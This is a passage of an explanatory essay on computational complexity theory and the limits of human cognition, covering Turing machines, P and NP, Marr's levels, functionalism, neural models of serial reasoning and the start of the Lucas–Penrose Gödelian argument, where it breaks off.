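# Computational complexity and the limits of human cognition

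## Turing machines, complexity classes and theories of cognition

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time and memory it takes to solve them. It mostly studies how these requirements grow with the size of the problem. Doubling the size may double the work, quadruple it, or make the problem impractical to solve. Many cognitive scientists describe the mind as a system that computes, so the theory seems to apply to people too. If thinking is a kind of computation, people cannot solve a problem in a reasonable time if no computation can.

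Supporters and critics of that inference draw on the same few ideas, most of which go back to a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

### A machine that adds one

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person working out the digits of a number to a very simple machine. The machine has a tape instead of paper, divided into a row of squares that each hold one symbol or nothing. Its current state, one of a finite list, corresponds to what the person keeps in mind. Turing made the list finite because human memory is limited. The machine scans one square at a time. The symbol there and the current state determine which symbol the machine writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. A finite table lists all these responses. The tape never runs out, so a Turing machine is an abstract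 object that no real device can fully match.

The table below, adapted from the University of Cambridge's *Turing Machine Example Programs*, defines a machine that adds 1 to any binary number. In binary notation, the columns from right to left are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so 1011 means 8 + 2 + 1, or eleven.

| State | Symbol scanned | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (find the right-hand end) | 0 or 1 | same symbol | right | 0 |
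| 0 | blank | blank | left | 1 |
| 1 (add and carry) | 0 | 1 | left | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | left | 1 |
| 1 | blank | 1 | right | 2 |
| 2 (go back to the end) | 0 or 1 | same symbol | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | blank | left | stop |

Suppose the tape holds 1011 and the machine starts on the leftmost digit in state 0. It moves right past the four digits to a blank, then steps back onto the last digit and enters state 1. That digit is a 1, so the machine writes 0 and moves left, staying in state 1, which is how this table carries. It does the same with the next digit, also a 1. The digit after that is a 0, so the machine writes 1, which uses up the carry, and enters state 2. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. In state 2 the machine returns to the right-hand end and stops, after thirteen steps in total.

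Turing contended that operations of this kind include every operation a person uses in computing a number. Alonzo Church, an American logician, had reached an equivalent definition of computability by a different route, and the resulting claim now carries both their names. In a common formulation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if it follows a fixed procedure that a person with enough paper and patience could complete without any insight. Nobody can prove the thesis, because this notion of an effective procedure is informal. The evidence for it is that, as Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014) point out in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science*, every attempt so far to make the notion exact, from Church's lambda calculus to cellular automata and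 quantum computers, has picked out the same class of problems.

Turing added two results that matter for the comparison with minds. The first is that one fixed machine, the universal machine, can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes if that machine's table, a finite list of symbols, is written on its tape. This led to the idea that one piece of hardware can run any program, and so to the idea that a mind might be related to a brain as a program is to a computer. The second is that no general procedure can determine, for every table, whether the machine it describes will go on printing digits for ever. There are therefore well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve, however long it runs.

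### Problems, instances and growth

Complexity theory studies problems that a machine can solve in principle. A problem is a general mapping from inputs to correct outputs, such as adding 1 to a binary number, and adding 1 to 1011 is one instance of that problem. No single instance is hard in the theory's sense, because someone could build its answer into a machine's table. The theory instead measures the difficulty of a whole problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, usually written $n$ and measured in symbols.

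The adding machine takes 9 steps on 1010, 13 on 1011 and 15 on 1111, where the carry runs the full length of the number. For $n$ digits, a row of 1s takes the most steps, $3n + 3$. This maximum over all inputs of a given size is the worst-case running time. Claims about complexity refer to the worst case unless stated otherwise, and randomly drawn instances may be far easier.

Growth rates differ so much that they outweigh most other considerations. *Cognition and Intractability*, a textbook for cognitive scientists by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, includes a table of running times at an assumed speed of 100 steps a second, part of which is shown below.

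| Input size $n$ | $n$ steps | $n^2$ steps | $2^n$ steps | $n!$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 ms | 1 sec | 10 sec | 10.1 hours |
| 20 | 200 ms | 4 sec | 2.9 hours | 7.7 million centuries |
| 30 | 299 ms | 9 sec | 4.1 months | $8.4 \times 10^{20}$ centuries |
| 40 | 400 ms | 16 sec | 3.5 centuries | $2.6 \times 10^{36}$ centuries |
| 100 | 1 sec | 1.7 min | $4.0 \times 10^{18}$ centuries | $3.0 \times 10^{146}$ centuries |

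An algorithm that looks at each option once takes about $n$ steps, and one that compares every option with every other takes about $n^2$. These are polynomial times because they grow as a fixed power of $n$. An algorithm that examines every possible combination of options takes $2^n$ steps, which is exponential time, and one that examines every possible order takes $n!$. A person who checked 100 combinations per second would need about four months to go through every combination of 30 options, and three and a half centuries for 40 options.

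Extra speed helps little, because each additional option doubles the work. A brain ten times as fast would get through about three more options in the same time, and even one that examined a million combinations at once would get through only about twenty more. But exhaustive search is manageable when there are few options. With 10 options it takes ten seconds, and many choices people face are about that size. Fixed-parameter tractability, a refinement of the theory, deals with problems where the combinatorial explosion depends on one feature of the input that may stay small even when the input is large.

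### P, NP and what makes a problem hard

The class P contains the yes/no problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, P serves as a formal criterion for which problems are feasible to decide. The criterion is crude, because an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but useless in practice, while one that takes $1.01^n$ steps is exponential but quite quick for inputs of a few hundred symbols. Its advantage is that P contains the same problems for all the usual designs of computer. Some problems that take time proportional to $n$ on a machine with several tapes take time proportional to $n^2$ on a machine with one, but both times are polynomial. This robustness is the reason anyone can hope to apply P to a brain, whose design resembles none of these machines.

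Many problems that people care about have no known polynomial algorithm, although checking a proposed answer is easy. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Yet a clerk can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking at 44,850 pairs. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) The general form of the friendship problem, which asks whether any given network contains $k$ mutual friends for any given number $k$, is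 in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a machine that can find the answer quickly needs no evidence.

Reductions connect these problems to one another. A reduction is a quick translation that turns every instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer, so A cannot be much harder than B. For example, suppose A is the problem of deciding whether a network contains $k$ people of whom no two are friends, and B is the problem of deciding whether it contains $k$ people who are all friends with one another. Replacing every friendship with a non-friendship, and vice versa, turns an instance of A into an instance of B. A fast method for B therefore also gives a fast method for A.

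A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way. A polynomial algorithm for a single NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. The friendship problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the shortest tour through a list of cities; Fortnow counts tens of thousands of equivalent problems. Cognitive tasks usually involve finding the best option or the most probable explanation rather than answering a yes/no question. If the yes/no version of such a task is NP-hard, so is the task itself, because anyone who can find the best combination can also say whether some combination is worth at least a given amount.

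PSPACE contains the problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The adding machine shows how a very long search can fit in a small amount of memory. Let a string of $n$ binary digits stand for a choice among $n$ options, with a 1 for each option taken, so 1011 takes the first, third and fourth. Adding 1 gives 1100, and repeated adding runs through every possible choice. The search takes $2^n$ rounds but reuses the same $n$ squares of tape. A machine can try every possible piece of evidence for any problem in NP in the same way, so PSPACE contains all of NP. The hardest problems in PSPACE include questions about who wins a game, where the value of each move depends on every possible reply.

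### What was known in late 2026

The definitions leave it possible that P and NP are the same class. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, describes the question as whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. The question dates from 1971 and was still open on 3 December 2026, partly because mathematicians have proved three barriers, each of which rules out a family of proof techniques.

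In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. The analogue concerns calculations that use only additions and multiplications, and complexity theorists had treated it as a warm-up since the late 1970s. Afterwards the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, said he was 96 per cent confident that P differs from NP, but would not guess whether a proof was a day or more than a year away. Fortnow is as convinced that the classes differ, but he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.

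The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another assumption, has been refuted. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true/false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ rounds, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time exponential in $n$. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with an algorithm whose running time eventually drops below $c^n$ for every $c$ above 1. Such a time can still outgrow every polynomial, so the refutation does not settle whether P equals NP. However, every lower bound that theorists derived from the hypothesis has lost that support.

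This changes little in practice, which is instructive for anyone who wants to apply the theory to people. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider calculated that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold. Fortnow makes a similar point about P versus NP. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing software copes well with the instances people care about.

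NP-hardness implies that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time only if P and NP are different. Van Rooij and colleagues adopt this as a working assumption, and any argument from NP-hardness to a conclusion about minds needs it too. Arguments from PSPACE-hardness need only the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE, which could be true even if P equalled NP. Turing's proof that no machine can solve certain problems needs no such assumption, and neither does a proof that a problem is in P.

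### Machines weaker than Turing's

Computations can be ranked by how much time and memory they need, or by the kind of memory they need. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. It reads its input once, from left to right, and then accepts or rejects it. With two states it can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but no finite automaton can check whether brackets match at every depth of nesting. An automaton with a hundred states, for example, must end up in the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets between 1 and 101. It then treats the two cases alike, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. It can match brackets at any depth by adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. It cannot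 recognise strings such as aaabbbccc, with equal runs of three letters, because matching the b's against the a's empties the stack, leaving nothing to compare with the c's. A Turing machine can, because it can go back over its tape and count again. These differences in power have been proved unconditionally. Everything a pushdown automaton can recognise is also in P, so this hierarchy distinguishes among problems that the time classes would mostly count as easy. Linguists and psychologists have used it to study what kind of memory a sentence demands.

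### Marr's three levels

All these results concern mathematical problems, whereas the brain is a physical organ. Most cognitive scientists connect the two with a scheme that the vision researcher David Marr set out in his book *Vision* (1982) and illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's computational level describes which function from inputs to outputs a system computes and why that function suits the job. A cash register adds, and Marr argued that addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, paying for them in two piles does not change the total, and buying an item and then returning it for a refund brings the total to zero. He thought these conditions single out addition. They come close, but the cube root of the sum of the cubes also satisfies all four.

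We can also ask how the register adds. It might store the prices in decimal and add from the right-hand column, carrying when a sum exceeds nine, or it might store them in binary and work roughly like the machine in the table above. Marr called this the level of representation and algorithm. The level of hardware implementation concerns what the device is made of. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr's favourite example was a noughts-and-crosses machine that two engineers had built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

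He thought the levels were only loosely connected, and that much confusion comes from answering a question at the wrong one. His example was the complaint that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. He replied that this is a difference between algorithms, and that a serial program can do anything a parallel program can. The serial program may take longer, but if the amount of parallel hardware is fixed, it is slower only by a fixed factor. As the growth table shows, a fixed factor makes little difference when the number of steps grows as $2^n$.

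Complexity results apply to computational-level theories because these theories specify a function and leave the algorithm open. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that how hard a function is to compute is a property of the function itself, just as being uncomputable is. A claim that a function is NP-hard therefore covers every algorithm for it, including those nobody has thought of. If a psychologist proposes that people compute a particular function when they choose, reason or perceive, and that function turns out to be NP-hard, the theory faces a problem even before any experiment on how people compute it. According to Isaac and colleagues, when people appear to solve a task that has no efficient solution, researchers usually take this as evidence that they are solving a different, simpler problem.

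The argument has gaps. NP-hardness concerns exact answers to all instances of a problem as they grow without limit, but people mostly meet instances of modest size, perhaps of an easier kind, and get some of them wrong. A theorist can reply that a theory should specify which instances and errors it covers, and that many theories do not. The strength of that reply depends on the theory.

Two questions about people remain. The first is whether the Turing machine is a useful model of the mind. It cannot be a literal description, since the brain has no endless tape, and the Church–Turing thesis by itself covers only a person following a fixed procedure. Isaac and colleagues endorse a psychological version, on which the human mind can solve only computable problems. They reach it by adding the premise that the mind is a physical system, which works only if physical systems in general can do nothing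 a Turing machine cannot. The second question is whether complexity classes limit the mind, so that a proof that a function is intractable is a good reason to deny that people compute it. On the Tractable Cognition thesis, human cognitive capacities can only be functions computable with realistic resources. This implies that complexity classes do limit the mind, provided someone can specify what "realistic" means.

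## The person calculating with pencil and paper

Turing modeled his machine on a person doing calculations. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did arithmetic by hand according to fixed rules, and thousands of them worked in businesses, government departments and research institutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that by a "computable" number Turing meant one that such a person could work out. Whether the machine is also a useful model of the mind depends on what he assumed about the clerk and how well those assumptions hold for thinking in general.

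### Turing's assumptions about the clerk

Turing pictured the clerk writing on squared paper, as in a child's arithmetic book. He replaced the page with a single strip of squares because he thought that nothing essential to calculation depends on the second dimension. (The logician Robin Gandy, his former student, later complained that he had argued this much too briefly.)

The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols. A symbol is a patch of ink inside a square, and among infinitely many possible patches some would look so alike that nobody could tell them apart. Turing assumed for the same reason that only finitely many states of mind matter to a calculation. If there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the clerk would confuse them. Neither limit restricts the clerk much, because the clerk can string several symbols together, as we do when we write 17, and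 can write down whatever is too much to keep in mind.

The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at one glance, a limit Turing called B. In his example, few people can see without counting that 9999999999999999 has one more digit than 999999999999999. From one glance to the next, the clerk's attention can shift by at most L squares. Turing also considered jumps to a marked place, such as a numbered theorem earlier in a paper, and argued that people can make them directly only while the numbers are short. To find Theorem 157767733443477, a reader would have to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, so the apparent jump is a long series of small steps.

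He assumed, lastly, that any change to the page breaks down into changes of one symbol at a time, and that the clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Each assumption has a counterpart in the machine:

| The clerk | The machine |
|---|---|
| writes on squared paper | has a tape of squares |
| can tell apart finitely many symbols | has a finite alphabet |
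| has finitely many relevant states of mind | has finitely many internal states |
| takes in at most B squares at a glance | scans at most B squares at once |
| shifts attention by at most L squares | moves by at most L squares in a step |
| changes one symbol at a time | writes one symbol in a step |
| acts on the symbols in view and the state of mind | follows a table that lists a response to each combination of state and scanned symbols |

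An ordinary Turing machine, which scans one square and moves one square at a time, can do the clerk's work with a longer table and more steps. Suppose the clerk reads three digits at a glance. The machine reads them one after another and uses its state to record those already read. For each of the clerk's states of mind, it needs 111 states: one for having read nothing, ten for the possible first digits and a hundred for the possible first two.

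The assumption about states of mind is the easiest to doubt, and Turing offered a second version of the argument that avoids it. In this version, a clerk does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets the work. To resume, the clerk needs a note with instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. The note replaces the state of mind, and it is a finite string of symbols on paper.

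The logician Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but thought Turing had overlooked that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. (This differs from the better-known attempt to prove, from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that minds outdo machines.) Turing himself had come close to Gödel's idea. No single machine can produce the sequence of digits that records, for each machine in turn, whether it goes on printing for ever. Turing wrote that, for all anyone knew, people might be able to work out any given number of those digits, but at some point they would need an essentially new method to find more.

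The argument covers a person carrying out a procedure, not how people invent procedures, recognise faces or learn languages. Even for the clerk, it establishes only that if the list of limits is right, a Turing machine can do any calculation a clerk can. Gandy said that Turing had outlined a proof of this conditional. Nobody has proved that the list is right, and Turing described every argument for his thesis as an appeal to intuition.

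### From the clerk to the mind

In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts extended the study of computation from the clerk to the brain in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent, depending on which of its inputs are active, and showed that networks of such units can carry out any operation of elementary logic. A network that can read and write on a tape could compute exactly what Turing machines compute. Without a tape, a network has only finitely many firing patterns, so it is a finite automaton.

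Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, connected computability to the question of how mind relates to body, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam then used the machine table as the basis for a theory of what mental states are. His theory is a form of functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines as the doctrine that what makes something a particular type of mental state is its role in a system, whatever its internal constitution.

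Block's *What is functionalism* explains the idea with a device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. In state S1, an incoming 1 makes the device output "Odd" and switch to S2. In state S2, an incoming 1 makes it output "Even" and switch back to S1. An incoming 0 changes nothing. These rules completely define S1 and S2, and the device could consist of gears, transistors or people passing notes.

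Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is a state of this sort. He adapted the Turing machine into what he called a probabilistic automaton, in which transitions between states may be probabilistic and sensory inputs and motor outputs replace the tape. On his account, an organism that can feel pain has a particular kind of table, which probably includes preferences, some ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body. The organism is in pain when it receives certain inputs that it strongly disprefers.

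He argued for this by comparing it with the rival view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that view has to find one such state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and in no creature that is not in pain. The same has to be possible for every other psychological state, so the view fails if, say, hunger goes with different chemistry in a mammal and an octopus. But we already attribute hunger to both animals because they behave similarly, and similar behaviour is some evidence of a similar table.

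Putnam admitted that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so the theory depends on saying which kind of table matters. Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, argued that this can't be done. Two unfamiliar devices, one made of silicon and one of water pipes, might both be built to run the same four-state table. If we describe them molecule by molecule, we get two different and enormously complicated tables, and we may never find the builder's four states. If we are free to choose the description, we can probably match either device to one built from a randomly chosen table. Equivalence between Turing machines is therefore either too hard or too easy to find, and either way it doesn't distinguish things with minds from things without. Putnam himself gave up the theory, and Closer To Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism* lists a 1988 chapter of his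 called "Why Functionalism Didn't Work".

Eliasmith's other objection matters more for complexity. He described two devices that compute the same function, classifying an approaching object as friend or foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They are equivalent as Turing machines, but if the object is a foe, the slower one may never get to answer. He concluded that a useful classification of minds has to specify bounds on time and complexity. The Tractable Cognition thesis has a similar aim, but complexity classes ignore fixed factors like the several-hundredfold difference in speed between his two devices.

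### A Turing machine made of neurons

Putnam's theory left the states unspecified. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011), in *The human Turing machine*, tried to say what those states might be in a brain. They accept that most of the brain is nothing like a Turing machine, since its some hundred billion neurons work in parallel, respond in a graded way and change with learning. But they think conscious, deliberate reasoning proceeds one step at a time on top of this parallel activity.

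Computer models of cognition such as ACT-R use productions, which are rules with a condition and an action. A production corresponds to one line in a Turing machine's table, and working memory corresponds to the tape. One example shows how productions and working memory interact. A person sees three patches of moving dots on a screen, one in the centre, one above it and one below. If the central dots move up, the upper patch matters, and if they move down, the lower one does. The person then has to look left or right, according to the motion in the patch that matters.

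1. Neurons that respond to motion process all the patches in parallel and pass their signals on to two groups of neurons. One group stands for the production "use the upper patch" and the other for "use the lower patch".
2. The two groups race. Each accumulates evidence, so its firing rate climbs, and each inhibits the other.
3. One group reaches a threshold and sets off a burst of firing that spreads widely through the brain. The authors call this ignition. It turns graded, noisy evidence into a single discrete choice.
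4. The burst changes working memory. Neurons that store the current stage of the task strengthen the response to the chosen patch and open its connections to the next set of competitors.
5. A new race begins, this time between "look left" and "look right", and the winner moves the eyes.

Each cycle takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds, so the machine performs four to ten steps per second. One conjecture is that this slow pace does little harm because each step involves so much parallel work.

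Some recordings from monkeys fit this picture. The monkeys traced a curve from the point they were looking at to a coloured marker, then searched for a disc of the same colour. Neurons in the primary visual cortex first responded about 41 milliseconds after the display appeared. Activity for the traced curve rose at about 192 milliseconds, and activity for the matching disc rose at about 435. The two operations therefore happened in sequence, although the recordings do not show the race between rules that is supposed to have ordered them.

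Evidence that people work serially comes mainly from experiments in which they try to do two things at once. In experiments on the psychological refractory period, people perform two unrelated tasks as fast as possible, using different senses and different responses. If the second task starts before the first is finished, the second response is late, even though nothing in the tasks themselves prevents doing both at once. In experiments on the attentional blink, two targets appear in quick succession and something else covers up the second. People who have just identified the first target often fail to see the second, within roughly the same window of time as the refractory period. People are also bad at noticing the delay in the refractory period, which suggests that the conscious part of the process handles one task at a time.

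The queue is not strict, however. People who add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5 seem to start comparing before they have finished adding. While people work on one task, cues they don't consciously see can partly activate the brain network for another. Zylberberg and colleagues call strict seriality a first approximation and explain the overlap as races that have started but haven't reached the threshold. That is plausible, but allowing for both a queue and some overlap makes the model harder to refute.

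*A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated network of neurons that runs a program of this kind, counting from any starting number to any final number. One variable holds the current count and another holds the target. The network compares them, adds one if they differ, and repeats. To store a value, it briefly strengthens the connections between the neurons for a variable and the neurons for a number. These connections fade within a few hundred milliseconds, which makes working memory a poor tape compared with paper. The researchers set every parameter by hand and did not address how a brain would learn them. The design shows that neuron-like parts can run a loop, but not that our neurons do.

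The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have proposed a related but more abstract model, the Conscious Turing Machine. Many processors, each with its own expertise, compete to place a piece of information in a short-term memory that holds only one piece at a time. The machine then broadcasts the winning piece to every processor before the next competition. Despite its name, it is not technically a Turing machine. The Blums use it to define what it would mean for a machine to be conscious of something, and it sets no particular limit on what people can compute.

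### The objection that brains are finite

A brain has a limited number of neurons, while a Turing machine's tape never runs out, so some critics conclude that a person is at most a very large finite automaton and that results about Turing machines don't apply to people.

This objection is persuasive partly because people call the tape the machine's memory, a usage that *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* describes as in tune with today's computer parlance. That makes it sound as if Turing credited people with unlimited memory. But the tape stands for paper, so his model of the person was finite from the start, and only the supply of paper is unlimited. A person with enough paper can check brackets nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can do.

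The objection is literally correct about a person without paper. It is also correct about a laptop, but the description it recommends is impractical for both. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number has a table of seven rows. If its tape has only twenty squares, it is a finite system, but describing it as a finite automaton means listing every combination of state, position and tape contents, about 209 billion in all. Adding one square raises the number to about 659 billion and requires a new list. The same seven-row table describes the machine in both cases and shows that it carries digits in the same way. People who learn to add can likewise handle longer sums than they have practised, given paper, so a description that treats each length as a separate device leaves out this general ability.

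The objection still matters for complexity theory because, strictly speaking, results about growth imply nothing about any fixed input size, where a system might have stored all the answers in advance. To draw a conclusion about people, a theorist has to show that the problem already takes too much computation at sizes people actually handle, as an exhaustive search over 40 options does.

### Parallel hardware and the invariance thesis

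Marr argued that a serial program can do the same work as a parallel one, only more slowly, so checking many things at once may not let the brain escape these limits. In 1984 Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas formulated a more general counterpart in complexity theory, the invariance thesis, which holds that reasonable machines can simulate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. One processor can imitate a thousand by doing each one's job in turn, so each parallel step takes about a thousand serial steps plus some bookkeeping. One consequence of the thesis is that P contains the same problems for every reasonable design of computer.

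The word "reasonable" excludes, for example, the accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary device that performs each step in half the time of the previous one. Such a device would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and could determine whether any ordinary Turing machine ever halts. The word also excludes a computer that acquires exponentially more processors as its input grows. The definition is a little circular, since it rules out whatever would break the thesis, and the claim about actual hardware is empirical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version from the computer scientist Andrew Yao: if any device computes a function in time $T(n)$, a Turing machine can compute it in time $T(n)^k$ for some fixed $k$. Theorists still debate whether quantum computers are a counterexample, but the neural models above do not rely on quantum effects. In those models the brain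 has a fixed number of slow parts, which makes it reasonable in the required sense.

A fixed number of neurons helps little against exponential growth. If each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons could check a whole combination of options on its own a hundred times a second, which is a generous assumption, the brain would check $10^{13}$ combinations a second. Each added option doubles the number of combinations, and $10^{11}$ is a little less than $2^{37}$, so the brain could handle only about 37 more options than a single neuron in the same time.

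| Options | Combinations | Time at $10^{13}$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | $8.8 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.9 seconds |
| 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 32 hours |
| 80 | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 3,800 years |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 4 billion years |

If we count each neuron's ten thousand or so connections as separate processors, we gain another 13 options. Many everyday choices involve fewer than 43 options, so if neurons could work as the first row assumes, NP-hardness would seldom be a problem. They can't, because a single neuron has no access to a whole combination and can't add up its value. If checking a combination took a million neurons, the brain would have $10^5$ checkers and would gain about 17 options. Parallel hardware postpones the combinatorial explosion, and whether the delay matters depends on the size of the task and on how many neurons each check uses. It certainly matters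 for quick tasks such as spotting a target in a scene, where there is time for only a few steps in a row.

### Noise and continuous quantities

A brain is also noisy, and its signals vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine is exact and works with separate symbols. A probabilistic Turing machine adds noise by choosing some of its steps at random, as Putnam's automata do. Most complexity theorists expect this to give at most a polynomial speedup.

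Continuous quantities raise a harder question, because a machine that could store and manipulate real numbers with perfect precision could do things that no Turing machine can. Church's thesis is about what a human clerk can calculate, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, nothing about physical systems follows from it. A standard argument that continuous quantities don't matter is invalid for this reason. The philosopher John Searle, for example, wrote that a computer can simulate the brain because, by Church's thesis, it can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a series of steps. Whether a Turing machine can simulate every physical system to any desired accuracy is an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that obeys a familiar equation and starts from computable conditions, but whose later behaviour is not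 computable. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible.

For brains, though, noise is a good answer to the worry about continuity. If a neuron's signal fluctuates, two values that are close enough together have the same effect, so only finitely many levels make a difference. Turing had used the same reasoning about patches of ink. The mathematician John von Neumann added, in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), that errors accumulate in a long analogue calculation, and later steps amplify the early ones. Zylberberg and his co-authors present their threshold as a solution to this problem. Within a step the evidence is continuous, but each step ends in a discrete choice, which discards the accumulated noise before the next step. An analogue system that reasons through many steps therefore benefits from becoming partly digital.

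### Critics who want different tools

Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, accept everything the previous two sections say about complexity. They agree that no richer kind of computer can compute a function that a Turing machine can't, and that running times differ only polynomially. But they object that a Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, runs without interruption and stops with an answer, much like a 1950s computer with its stack of punched cards. They list seven features that it lacks: interaction, concurrency, processes that never end, real time, richer input, true randomness, and the ability of a program to inspect itself. An operating system, for instance, is not supposed to finish, and a computer can't recognise a double-click without a clock to measure the interval between the clicks.

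They think this distorts psychology in particular. In a typical experiment, the trials are independent and randomly ordered, so each one resembles a punched-card job. Outside the laboratory, what a person does affects what they perceive next, and the punched-card model does not include that loop.

A defender can treat each response as a function of everything that has happened so far, and ask how hard that function is to compute. Since Petters and Jung concede the polynomial bound, any proof of hardness still applies. Their argument is stronger against an earlier step, the theorist's choice of which function people compute. Someone who can ask a question, wait, look again or rearrange the objects on the table may never face the problem the theorist proved hard.

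In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) argue that complexity theory should move beyond both Turing machines and worst cases when applied to human societies, because a single serial machine is a poor model of many people who each hold part of the information. Several of the tools they recommend apply equally well to one person.

Average-case analysis studies how hard a problem is on typical inputs. One example is deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the labels on their nodes. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for all cases, but a quick test succeeds on almost all pairs of networks. Approximation theory looks for an answer within some factor of the best one, which seems closer to what people want from a decision. For some problems, though, even an approximate answer is NP-hard to find.

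They also recommend Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates in which many gates operate at once. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a different one can serve each input size, and the theory does not count the work of finding the right circuit. An equivalent model is a Turing machine given some "advice" that it doesn't have to compute and that depends only on the size of the input. Hamilton and colleagues compare advice to culture, since people rarely solve a problem from scratch and usually inherit methods that others have worked out. They note that the analogy is loose, because inherited wisdom, unlike advice in the theory, isn't always the best possible. Circuits also seem a natural model for a finite brain with fixed wiring. Even perfect advice would probably not make NP-hard problems easy. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if circuits of polynomial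 size could solve them, an infinite series of complexity classes above NP would collapse to its second level, which most theorists think unlikely.

Among existing work on individual minds, Hamilton and colleagues single out van Rooij's use of fixed-parameter tractability as a step beyond the Turing machine and the worst case, but it is a smaller step than they suggest. Fixed-parameter tractability uses the same machines and still considers the hardest input of each size. It adds only a second measurement, of the feature that makes the running time explode.

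## Gödel's theorem and the giant lookup table

Complexity theory measures resources such as the time and memory a computation needs, so it applies to the mind only if a computer with unlimited time and memory could do what the mind does. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve certain well-defined problems. If people could solve one of them, the Turing machine would be the wrong model of the mind and its running time would be irrelevant. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that people can do something no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in books published in 1989 and 1994.

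### A truth the machine cannot prove

Both men relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which allowed him to write an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove the negation of G. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

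*Penrose's Gödelian argument*, by the logician Solomon Feferman, gives a short, complete proof of a version of Gödel's theorem about Turing machines. Every Turing machine can be given a number. Suppose somebody builds a checker, a machine that takes two numbers, q and n, and halts only if machine q would run for ever on input n. It need not catch every such case. Let k be the number of the machine that, given n, runs the checker on the pair (n, n). On input k, this machine runs the checker on (k, k), so if the checker halted, machine k would halt too, and the checker would be wrong. So neither halts. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that machine k runs for ever on input k, but the checker can never detect it.

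Lucas's argument has five steps:

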